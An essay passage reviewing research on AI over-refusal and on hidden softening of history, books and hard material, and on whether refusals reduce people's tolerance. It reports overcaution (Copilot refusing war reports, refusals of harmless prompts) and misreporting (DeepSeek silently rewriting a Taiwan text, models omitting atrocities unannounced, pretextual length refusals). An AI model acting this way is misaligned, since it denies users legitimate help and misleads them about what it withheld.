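Over-refusal means declining a harmless or legitimate request. Researchers measure it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a test set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would never over-refuse but would not be safe. OR-Bench, released a year later by Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 harmless prompts generated by language models. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models trained for safety often refuse harmless requests.

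Rates in developers' own tests are now very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model on its own and with the standing instructions it gets in Anthropic's chat app.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, model alone | Harmless prompts refused, chat app | Harmful prompts handled safely, model alone | Harmful prompts handled safely, chat app |
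|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The app's instructions made every model safer but led to a few more needless refusals. For Fable 5.1, this meant about one needless refusal for every 300 harmless prompts. If one question in 20 were about a sensitive subject, and the test prompts were typical of such questions, a user would get a needless refusal about once in 6,000 questions. But nobody has shown that the prompts are typical, so we can't tell from the rate in the table how often ordinary users get needless refusals.

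Measured refusal rates can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's test. In *RefusalBench*, an outside benchmark that also includes borderline and dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), the same model refused 33% of the prompts classed as benign. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. Developers also revise their tests, which makes trends across models hard to follow.

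Anthropic's figures also leave out the classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how these safeguards affected Fable 5 in tests by two outside companies. Artificial Analysis found that the system sent about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, and Vals AI reported that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms but still block some harmless uses. These blocks are a serious nuisance for a biology student but probably matter little to someone reading about a massacre.

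Over-refusal tests don't detect softened answers, which is their main weakness as evidence on whether assistants protect users too much. Anthropic counts the prompts with which a model "declined to engage", so its count would miss a model that described a massacre but left out the killing.

### Limiting the answer instead of refusing the request

Early safety training largely taught models to either answer a request or refuse it. That works badly when people may ask the same question for very different reasons. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets may ask what dose is dangerous, and so may someone considering suicide. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed "safe completions" as an alternative. Li and colleagues summarise the idea as meeting the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. In this example, the model could list the symptoms of poisoning and tell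 the user to call emergency services at once, without naming a lethal dose.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly measures how well the model handles difficult conversations by checking whether its replies contain anything that OpenAI's policies disallow, rather than by how dangerous the requests look. It also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats", but it shows this comparison in a chart without giving the rates.

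Safe completions work better for dangerous instructions than for history. An answer about tablets can omit the lethal dose and still be useful, but an account of a massacre that omits the killing leaves out the main event. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, object that safe completions often obscure violence and historical atrocities, and that users may not realise anything is missing. This is a real danger, but they did not count how often it happens.

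Developers' published rules mostly favour openness, at least for adults. In February 2025, as Dai and colleagues note, OpenAI announced a change to its moderation policies to prioritise "intellectual freedom". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists several kinds of excessive caution as faults, including needless warnings, unrequested moral lectures and watering down a task without telling the user. The Chinese developer DeepSeek works under different rules, because Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

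OpenAI sets stricter limits on graphic violence, sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders for users it knows or predicts are under 18. Many people first study atrocities before 18, but OpenAI's tests for this group check whether the model keeps to the limits and don't check whether a 16-year-old can get a frank account of a genocide.

Developers also can't easily judge whether a user's stated historical purpose is real. Anthropic lists as a weakness that the model behind Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. A teacher might want this for a lesson on propaganda, but someone who wanted the propaganda itself could give the same reason.

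### Softened paraphrases

A model can soften material even when the user only wants it reworded. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences three times each, with no instruction about tone. The sentences contained expressions ranging from polite words to slurs. The model refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about 0.3%.

Ten linguists then rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. Of the sentences they rated taboo, only 15.6% were still taboo after paraphrasing, and about half had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became milder. Inconsistent ratings could explain some of this shift, since a sentence in the most offensive category can only move to a milder one. But inconsistency is unlikely to explain most of it, because polite sentences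 could only move to a more offensive category, and 87.1% of them stayed polite.

Users would often want this softening, but it is a problem for a historian who asks for a plain-English version of a racist speech, because the insults are evidence of how the speaker regarded the victims. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from July 2024, and newer models may keep more of the original tone, especially if the user asks them to.

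### Omission and euphemism in history

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models soften accounts of the past. The study paired each of 500 contested events, including wars, genocides and cover-ups, with two short accounts, one factual and one reflecting a distortion that a government or political movement had promoted. Five small or medium-sized models wrote about every event in 11 formats, such as a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other language models judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account than to the distorted one and, if it wasn't, identified what was wrong with it.

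When the prompts were neutral, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral-7B) of answers failed the comparison with the factual account. Few of the failures endorsed the distorted version outright. The most common fault overall was omitting or playing down the worst facts, such as calling a state-organised famine "agricultural difficulties". This softening made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 44.3% of Mistral-7B's, or roughly 6% and 14% of all their answers. Grok-3-mini more often treated the true and false versions as equally valid.

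It is hard to tell how much of this softening is protective. One prompt asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming it. Ortu and colleagues meant the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, but the model wrote about a fictitious dam burst that killed hundreds of people. This error came from ignorance or guesswork, not an attempt to spare the reader. Mistral-7B, the smallest of the five models, also did worst, as we would expect if many of the faults came from a lack of knowledge.

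Some omissions may suit the format. Social media posts (limited to 280 characters), museum labels and commemorative speeches were among the least factual answers, while fact checks and textbook passages were among the most factual. No historians took part who could say whether a particular label left out something essential. The judging models were also much less consistent about the type of fault than about whether there was one, giving the same verdict on the type only 59% of the time.

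When Ortu and colleagues asked the models for the distorted version of history, between 81% and 97% of answers failed the factual test. The same model can therefore be too quick both to tone down an atrocity and to help someone deny it.

### Warnings about challenged books

*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested six models on 200 books that people had tried to have restricted or removed in American schools and libraries, such as *Beloved* and *Gender Queer*, and 200 books with no record of such a challenge. Each model answered 17 prompts about each book. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers were refusals, but 44.6% of the answers about challenged books contained warning language, such as "mature content", compared with 33.3% of the answers about the other books.

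Yu and colleagues describe this as a shift from refusal to warning. They collected the answers only once, in February 2026, so they can't show that earlier models refused more often or warned less.

The gap also depended on the question. It was 2.7 percentage points when the prompt asked for a plot summary, 13.5 when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should read the book, and 19 when the prompt asked for a library note on why people had challenged the book. Many of the warnings counted in the library notes were probably just part of the answer, because an accurate note often has to mention explicit content and the researchers' software counted words such as "explicit" as warnings.

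The models Yu and colleagues tested seem to have brought up sex too readily for books in general, perhaps because many of the prompts asked whether a book was suitable for someone. They mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of answers about challenged books, although Yu and colleagues estimate that only about 65% of those books contain any. They also mentioned it in 44.5% of answers about the other books, of which about 5% contain any. Yu and colleagues also argue that models exaggerate the link between challenged books and sex, but the gap in mentions (43 points) is smaller than the gap in what the books contain (60 points).

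A warning doesn't remove anything by itself, and the answers about the two groups of books were about equally long. A warning might still discourage some readers, and the next section covers how people react.

### Has softening replaced refusal?

To measure how often assistants refuse or soften hard material, researchers need to put the same questions to older and newer models. Dai and colleagues came closest in the summer of 2025, when they asked models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues such as abortion, policing and censorship. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and its successor, GPT-5, 1.2%. DeepSeek's model refused about 2.5% of the time overall, but about 31% of the time on pages about subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

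Most of the fall in refusal rates from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may have little to do with sensitive material. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, by a rough calculation, the rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason. For example, GPT-4.1 cited length when refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet on more than 380 occasions it repeated a longer page. If some of these refusals were really about sensitive material, GPT-5 did improve, but the data can't show by how much.

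An assistant that refuses to repeat a page may still discuss its subject. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, citing the risk of defamation. It offered a neutral overview instead, so a user who had asked about the subject would probably have got an answer.

Dai and colleagues call such redirection, and other ways of not fully complying, deceptive. That seems too harsh when the model openly says it won't repeat the text, but fairer when it changes the content without saying so. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek's model instead wrote that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". A user who didn't have the original would not have known that the text had changed. Dai and colleagues describe such cases but left them out of their refusal rates, so we can't tell from their results whether silent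 changes became more common as refusals fell.

A filter can hold back material even if the model would not. Dai and colleagues also ran the pages through an OpenAI moderation tool, which flagged 2.4% of them, about four fifths of those for violence. The flagged pages included one on human rights violations in Turkmenistan. Waddington complained of the same kind of mistake when a program flagged the word "genocide".

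Refusal rates can also change without notice. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks, while GPT-5's did not rise. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the rise was about four pages, but it shows how quickly a single audit can go out of date.

Developers can limit an assistant in ways that users can't see. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a restriction that made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models, without their being told. The restriction had nothing to do with upsetting material, but a developer could in principle limit accounts of violence the same way.

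Visible refusal is now a small problem for adults who ask about history, politics or books, except on subjects that a government wants suppressed. The evidence doesn't show that hidden softening has grown to replace it. Ferrara and colleagues found heavy softening in a model from 2024, so softening is not new, and Ortu and colleagues tested each model only once. A better test would give older and newer versions of the leading assistants the same questions about atrocities. Historians who didn't know which model had produced each answer could then count the essential facts missing and check whether the answer disclosed any omissions.

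## Do refusals and softened answers make people less able or willing to face hard material?

The charge that assistants protect too much usually comes with a prediction: people who no longer come across massacres, slurs or bitter disputes will become less able to bear them, or will stop wanting to know about them. No published study seems to have tested this directly. The prediction depends on four claims:

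1. Users often get refusals or softened answers when they ask about hard material.
2. They don't find the missing material elsewhere.
3. Seeing less of it makes them less able or less willing to face it.
4. The loss carries over from the chatbot to books, classrooms and conversations.

A softened answer about history can misinform readers even if it doesn't affect their tolerance for hard material. But the prediction that refusals and softened answers make people less able or willing to face such material depends on all four claims being true. The first claim is doubtful for outright refusals, which now seem rare when adults ask about history, politics or books, but more plausible for softened answers.

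### The arguments on each side

The critics' best argument comes from clinical psychology. Someone who is afraid of dogs crosses the street to avoid one, feels relieved, and is more likely to cross the street next time. They never find out that the dog would have ignored them. Exposure therapy breaks this cycle by having people face what they fear, usually in gradual steps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) reports that critics of these warnings, which tell people that material may be upsetting, use the same reasoning. They say the warnings encourage avoidance, whereas evidence-based treatment discourages it. An assistant that declines to describe a massacre might likewise stop a user from learning that they can cope with the description.

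Critics also argue that education requires hard subjects. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* recounts that the University of Chicago publicly opposed trigger warnings in 2016 because it thought they let people "retreat from ideas and perspectives at odds with their own". El Touny (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI assistants in *Silenced by Design*. Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise a report and a magazine article on the use of AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content", and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. El Touny accepts the need for safety measures but would have preferred a note about graphic material or an age check.

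Defenders reply that some users are vulnerable. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. The professionals generally wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human help, because nobody can predict how someone in that state will take a chatbot's reply. One user was angry when ChatGPT told them to seek help, but later decided it had done "the right thing".

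This protection is often weak in practice. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots with a suicidal user who kept turning down suggestions of outside help. Eight stopped suggesting it after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations. They may still have helped in other ways. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 stopped giving crisis lines but still asked whether the user was safe.

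The two sides mostly have different people in mind. An argument for protecting a suicidal user doesn't justify protecting a student who is writing about a genocide. The analogy with exposure therapy is also loose. Most students who read about massacres don't have a phobia that needs treating, and unlike a therapist, a chatbot that answers every question frankly doesn't choose what someone faces or how fast.

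Defenders also point out that people can look elsewhere. El Touny's own example supports them, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the same material. El Touny answers that some people may have only Copilot, for instance because their employer provides nothing else. In an early test of five chatbots, Gizmodo's *We Tested AI Censorship* found that many refused to give information that a simple Google search would turn up, which makes the refusals look pointless but also fairly harmless.

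### How much do users miss?

A rough calculation helps here. Suppose a student asks an assistant n questions about atrocities in a year, the assistant holds something back in a share p of its answers, and the student finds the missing material elsewhere in a share r of those cases. The number of accounts the student misses, in whole or in part, is

n × p × (1 − r)

Suppose a student asks an AI assistant for 300 accounts a year. Anthropic reported that its chat app refused about one in 300 harmless but sensitive prompts. At that rate, a student who looks elsewhere after half of the refusals misses an average of half an account a year. Ortu and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4.1-mini softens about 6% of accounts. At that rate, a student who notices and follows up one softened account in ten misses the worst facts in about 16 accounts a year.

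So softening could easily matter 30 times as much as refusal, because it may happen more often and the reader may not notice it. But the figures for r are invented, and the 6% comes from a small, older model and includes omissions unrelated to protecting anyone.

The same numbers also count against the critics' prediction. A student who misses the worst facts in 16 accounts of atrocities has still read more than 280 frank ones, and seems unlikely to lose the ability to face such material. The prediction is more plausible for people whose assistant holds back most of the time on some subject, such as a teenager under strict limits on graphic violence or someone who asks a Chinese model about politics in China.

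However, having other sources nearby doesn't always correct a slanted answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people saw a page of search results on a debated health topic. Most of the pages also had an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms. The summaries shifted people's attitudes even though the search results were on the same page. If people don't correct for a slant with other sources in front of them, they are unlikely to look for facts they don't know are missing.

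### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to studying later behaviour, but it covers only the user's next message. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In such cases, which users get a refusal is almost random. Kireyev searched public logs of conversations with 15 models for these cases and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

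Some models appeared in two sets of logs, which gave 19 comparisons, 13 of them with enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and about 10 points for the version released in January 2024.

People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does, so a simple comparison of refused and answered users would have been misleading. For one model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

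Someone might stop writing after a refusal for at least three reasons. They may have given up on the subject, gone to a search engine, or had nothing to follow up, since a refusal gives a person less to ask about than an answer does. Only the first would support the critics, and chat logs don't show which one applies. Kireyev also studied only requests that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. The examples include a violent speech for a gangster and insults to shout at neighbours, which are quite different from a question about the Holocaust.

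Many users don't give up after a refusal. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. Others may try again in a new chat, which Kireyev's method would miss. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found that people writing stories with ChatGPT often edit and resend a prompt, usually in a new conversation, though this covers all edits, not just those made after a refusal. More than 40% of the story requests in their data were sexually explicit or otherwise crude, so this persistence isn't much evidence that users want to engage with difficult history. Poor answers also seem to annoy users more than refusals do, and they prompted most of the complaints in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025).

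A refusal meant to protect someone can add friction, because it leaves the user to do the work. If Copilot won't summarise a report on a war, a determined reader has to read the report, which is longer and probably more upsetting than the summary would have been. El Touny values AI summaries of such material partly because they protect the reader's health.

When an assistant leaves people to do the work themselves, their response probably depends on how much they need to finish it. *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025) asked 62 software engineers how their motivation changed when an assistant failed to help. Forty-eight said it was unaffected and 13 said it fell. Some of those 13 switched to other methods and some stopped altogether. The engineers were describing wrong answers to coding problems rather than refusals, and they needed to finish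 the work for their jobs. Someone who was idly curious about a famine might give up more easily.

### Which refusals do people prefer?

Three studies asked people what they thought of refusals, but none tested whether refusals changed what people could or would do later. The studies do help show what companies would build if they tried to please users.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people each rated eight chatbot replies while imagining a particular motive for the request. If the request was for classic jokes, for instance, the motive was either to compile a light-hearted book or to find jokes that could offend people. The replies were full answers, flat refusals, refusals with a reason, offers of something related, or partial answers that seemed cooperative but were deliberately vague.

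People liked full answers best and flat refusals least, and the motive they imagined having made hardly any difference. Of the four ways of refusing, they preferred the vague partial answer, which caused less than half as much dissatisfaction as a flat refusal. They also rated it as more transparent than a flat refusal, although it was the only one of the four in which the assistant never said it was withholding anything.

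Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers as a way to keep users both safe and satisfied. That is reasonable for requests that could help someone hurt others, but it is bad advice for questions about history, because the style that pleases users most is also the least likely to send them to another source. The nine models in the study seldom gave partial answers, and the reward models, which score answers during training, mostly rated such answers low. So, at least in 2025, companies had not yet trained assistants to please users in this way. The participants were also role-playing and had no real use for the answers, so someone revising for an exam might find a vague reply much more irritating than they did.

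In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. Some answers were true and some false, and most participants saw refusals for either two or four of the questions. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at only about 1.2 out of 5. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

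Participants weren't told which answers were false. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they had some suspicion, but they weren't knowingly choosing a falsehood over a refusal. The refusals were also for lack of knowledge ("I couldn't find sufficient relevant information"), and Nahar and colleagues left out questions on politics and religion. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike getting no answer, but it is weak evidence of how they react when an assistant tries to shield them.

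Nahar and colleagues also measured how much people dislike uncertainty in general. Those who disliked it more rated systems that refused lower overall and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. But they preferred answers to refusals by about the same margin as everyone else. Disliking a refusal is apparently normal and not a sign of unusually low tolerance for uncertainty.

Tang and colleagues also surveyed 53 people, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were professionals. They rated the likely effects of refusals in scenarios taken from news reports and Reddit, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49, or slightly harmful, for effects within the same day and 4.07, or about neutral, for effects over days, months or longer. These ratings are opinions about other people's cases, and only 13 of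 the 32 users had ever been refused themselves. The scenarios were also mostly bad experiences, because those are the ones people post about.

The closest evidence of the harm that critics predict comes from the interviews. One user mentioned getting tired after a single drink now that they were older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told them to see a doctor. The user said that such replies made the conversation feel unsafe and even watched. A person who feels that way may well stop raising personal subjects, at least with that chatbot. Another user described feeling ashamed after a flat refusal, but still came to prefer flat refusals to gentle changes of subject, because "you know when it's happening". This user had long experience of both, and their preference was the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found among their participants.

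*How Information Quality Shapes Trust and Information-Seeking Behavior In AI Chatbot Interactions* (Unlutabak, Velioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on how people search for information after clear or vague answers from an AI assistant. The experiment uses trivia questions, so even a conclusive result would leave open how people search after vague answers about disturbing material.

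### Do warnings make people avoid things?

Psychologists have studied trigger warnings for much longer than refusals by AI. Bridgland and colleagues combined the results of 12 studies, most of which included both trauma survivors and other people. In the table, the number of studies behind each finding comes from APS's *Caution*, and the effect sizes come from the 2022 preprint, as reported in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

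| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (d) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Trigger warnings made people more anxious beforehand but otherwise had very little effect. They didn't help people prepare, as supporters had hoped, or make them stay away, as critics had feared. In some studies, they drew people to the material instead. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* mentions people who clicked to uncover distressing images, perhaps because forbidden things are tempting.

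*Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* found that 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to. So people overestimate how easily a warning puts anyone off, especially other people. Predictions that cautious chatbots will make the public timid could be wrong for the same reason.

Assistants often attach warnings to challenged books. The result suggests that an adult who meant to read *Beloved* will probably still read it after being told that it contains mature content. But the studies of trigger warnings mostly tested people who were choosing for themselves. A parent who asks whether a 14-year-old should read the book may withhold it because of the warning.

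The studies also measured people at a single point in time. According to Life in Mind, Bridgland and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could build up. Someone who feels a little more anxious before each of several hundred accounts of violence might eventually start skipping them, though no results so far suggest this.

These findings may not fully apply to refusals. After a warning, the material is still available, and a reader who goes on finds out that it was bearable. A refusal might cause the same anxiety, since it implies that the subject is dangerous, but it gives the reader no material to face. The cycle of avoidance and relief that worries critics would then be more likely to start, though a person who looked the subject up on Wikipedia instead would avoid it. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

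The argument from exposure therapy hardly applies to softened answers, which are the more common problem, because the reader doesn't notice the omission. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a dog feels relieved, and that relief strengthens the habit of avoidance. A student who reads that "many villagers lost their lives" doesn't know that anything was left out, so they feel no relief and have no habit to strengthen. If softening makes people less willing to face hard material, it is probably because they don't know there is more to learn and so don't look for accounts of the killing.

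### What censorship does to curiosity

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested something close to this in an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to tools for getting around the state's internet blocks. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with quizzes that offered small prizes.

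Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used them to read foreign news. Encouraged students went from almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with about 13 minutes a week for American subscribers on the paper's website. The encouraged students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of the students who were new to uncensored internet paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

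This is a serious problem for the argument that people can always look elsewhere, because these students could do so for free and mostly didn't. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how valuable the blocked sites would be to them. Fear of the government is a less likely explanation, because a few quizzes would hardly have removed it.

The experiment can't show whether censorship had lowered the students' curiosity, because all of them had grown up with a blocked internet. It varied their access and encouragement, so it shows only what raised their interest. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang suggests that growing up with a blocked internet could be a powerful cause of low demand. But students in a country with a free press might also ignore foreign news until someone paid them to read it.

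The comparison with assistants has other limits. The Chinese state blocks many sources at once, for years, and also controls the domestic press and schools. A softened answer from one chatbot is a far weaker influence on someone who has television, teachers and a library. The blocked material was political news, and finding it dull or irrelevant is different from finding it unbearable. The students' interest also recovered after only four months of mild encouragement, so if softened answers do reduce curiosity, a good teacher could probably restore it.

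Visible blocking can increase curiosity. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts showing that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, demand for tools to get around the blocks rose, and people then used them to visit other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time. Chen and Yang also cite an experiment by Enke in which people formed biased beliefs because they failed to allow for information they hadn't been shown. A plain refusal from an assistant is more like the Instagram block, while a softened answer is more like Enke's experiment. An assistant that has to leave something out should therefore tell the user, even though users may like it less as a result.

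### Does the effect reach beyond the chat?

There is almost no evidence on whether a loss of ability or willingness to face hard material would carry over into the rest of life. Kireyev's data end at the next message, and the studies of trigger warnings end with the session. Liu and colleagues found that people skip more problems after using an assistant, but that finding concerns too much help with fractions and reading questions, not refusals or softened answers.

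In Chen and Yang's experiment, students who started reading foreign news learned more about protests in Hong Kong, trusted their government less and were more likely to plan on studying abroad. They also passed on some of what they learned. When a student who followed the foreign news knew about a censored event, their roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. By the same reasoning, years of softened accounts of the past may change what people and those around them believe about it. But these are changes in knowledge and opinion, and someone with a mistaken picture of a famine may still be able to read a survivor's account of it.

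For most adults, everyday life would probably keep any loss of tolerance from spreading, because they see violence in the news and in films, and face disagreement at work and at home, whatever their assistant does. Children and teenagers are a more serious concern because they may first learn about some subjects from an assistant and have no fuller account to compare it with. They might never develop the tolerance, and a study of adults who grew up without chatbots would not detect this.

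## Can an assistant help without weakening its user?

An assistant can give people less help than they ask for, or give it later, so that they keep doing part of the thinking themselves. This addresses only the criticism that assistants help too much. Users might accept fewer wrong answers while they have the assistant, and they might be more capable when they work without it. Most experiments have tested only for the first benefit.

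### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a decision so that people think it through instead of accepting the first answer. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried it with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

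Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, people had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people identified the main source of carbohydrates.

| Type of help | Correct, all meals | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
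| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. It made almost no difference to overall scores, perhaps because people also rejected some good advice. By a rough calculation, they were correct on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, versus 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so we can't tell whether committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

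On the full task, which included picking the best replacement, cognitive forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were already less likely to follow wrong answers, so cognitive forcing may be least useful to the people most likely to follow them.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three types of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving feedback, participants either answered questions about the plan's assumptions, considered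 what would happen if a step changed, did both or did neither.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most. But people who answered them relied on faulty drafts significantly less than people who answered the what-if questions, and not significantly less than people who had no questions, so this is weak evidence that any of the questions helped. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, although people who answered them missed errors most often.

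Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues tested people without AI afterwards. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on such designs covers a single session. People may learn to click through the questions, as they do with repeated warnings. De Jong also worries that people who reflect only when the software prompts them could come to depend on the prompts.

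### Hints in place of answers

Cognitive forcing delays the answer, whereas an assistant that gives only hints leaves the user to find it. In the Turkish school experiment, students with a hint-giving tutor avoided the loss seen with a plain chatbot, but they learned no more than students with books. After a semester of hints, the programming students in Zhou and colleagues' study were as persistent as other students. Hints therefore look fairly safe, but they don't reliably teach more than ordinary practice.

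Hints may also make an assistant's mistakes harder to catch than full solutions do. In an experiment that *AI Watchdog* describes, people relied on wrong answers less often when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less often still when they saw all of it. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. This is consistent with the checking rule. Seeing all the working may therefore be better for someone who needs a correct answer today, and a hint may be better for someone who wants to learn the method.

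### Charging for each request

If answers are too tempting, an assistant could charge for them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which people used five clues to put six objects in order. The 124 people in the analysis worked alone, then had a 20-minute session in which some could ask for help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and cost about 1.5 or 2.7 cents, while a solved puzzle earned 15 cents.

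| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Time per puzzle afterwards, without AI | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Rise in correctly placed objects per minute, start to end | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

People with cheap help asked for it twice as often, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. In the last part, all three groups placed objects about equally accurately, but the group that had cheap help was significantly slower. Since Wu and colleagues assigned the prices at random, this is some evidence that a small charge protects skill, but not that expensive help was better than no help.

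People who asked for help also did worse afterwards than people who didn't, placing 3.4 objects correctly per minute compared with 3.9. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because the people who didn't ask included 33 who could have, and someone who finds the puzzles easy has less reason to ask. Among people who started with equal ability, the number of requests had no clear relationship with improvement. People who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved slightly more. That fits the idea that trying first is what matters, but doesn't prove it, because people chose when to ask.

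### Twelve weeks of chess

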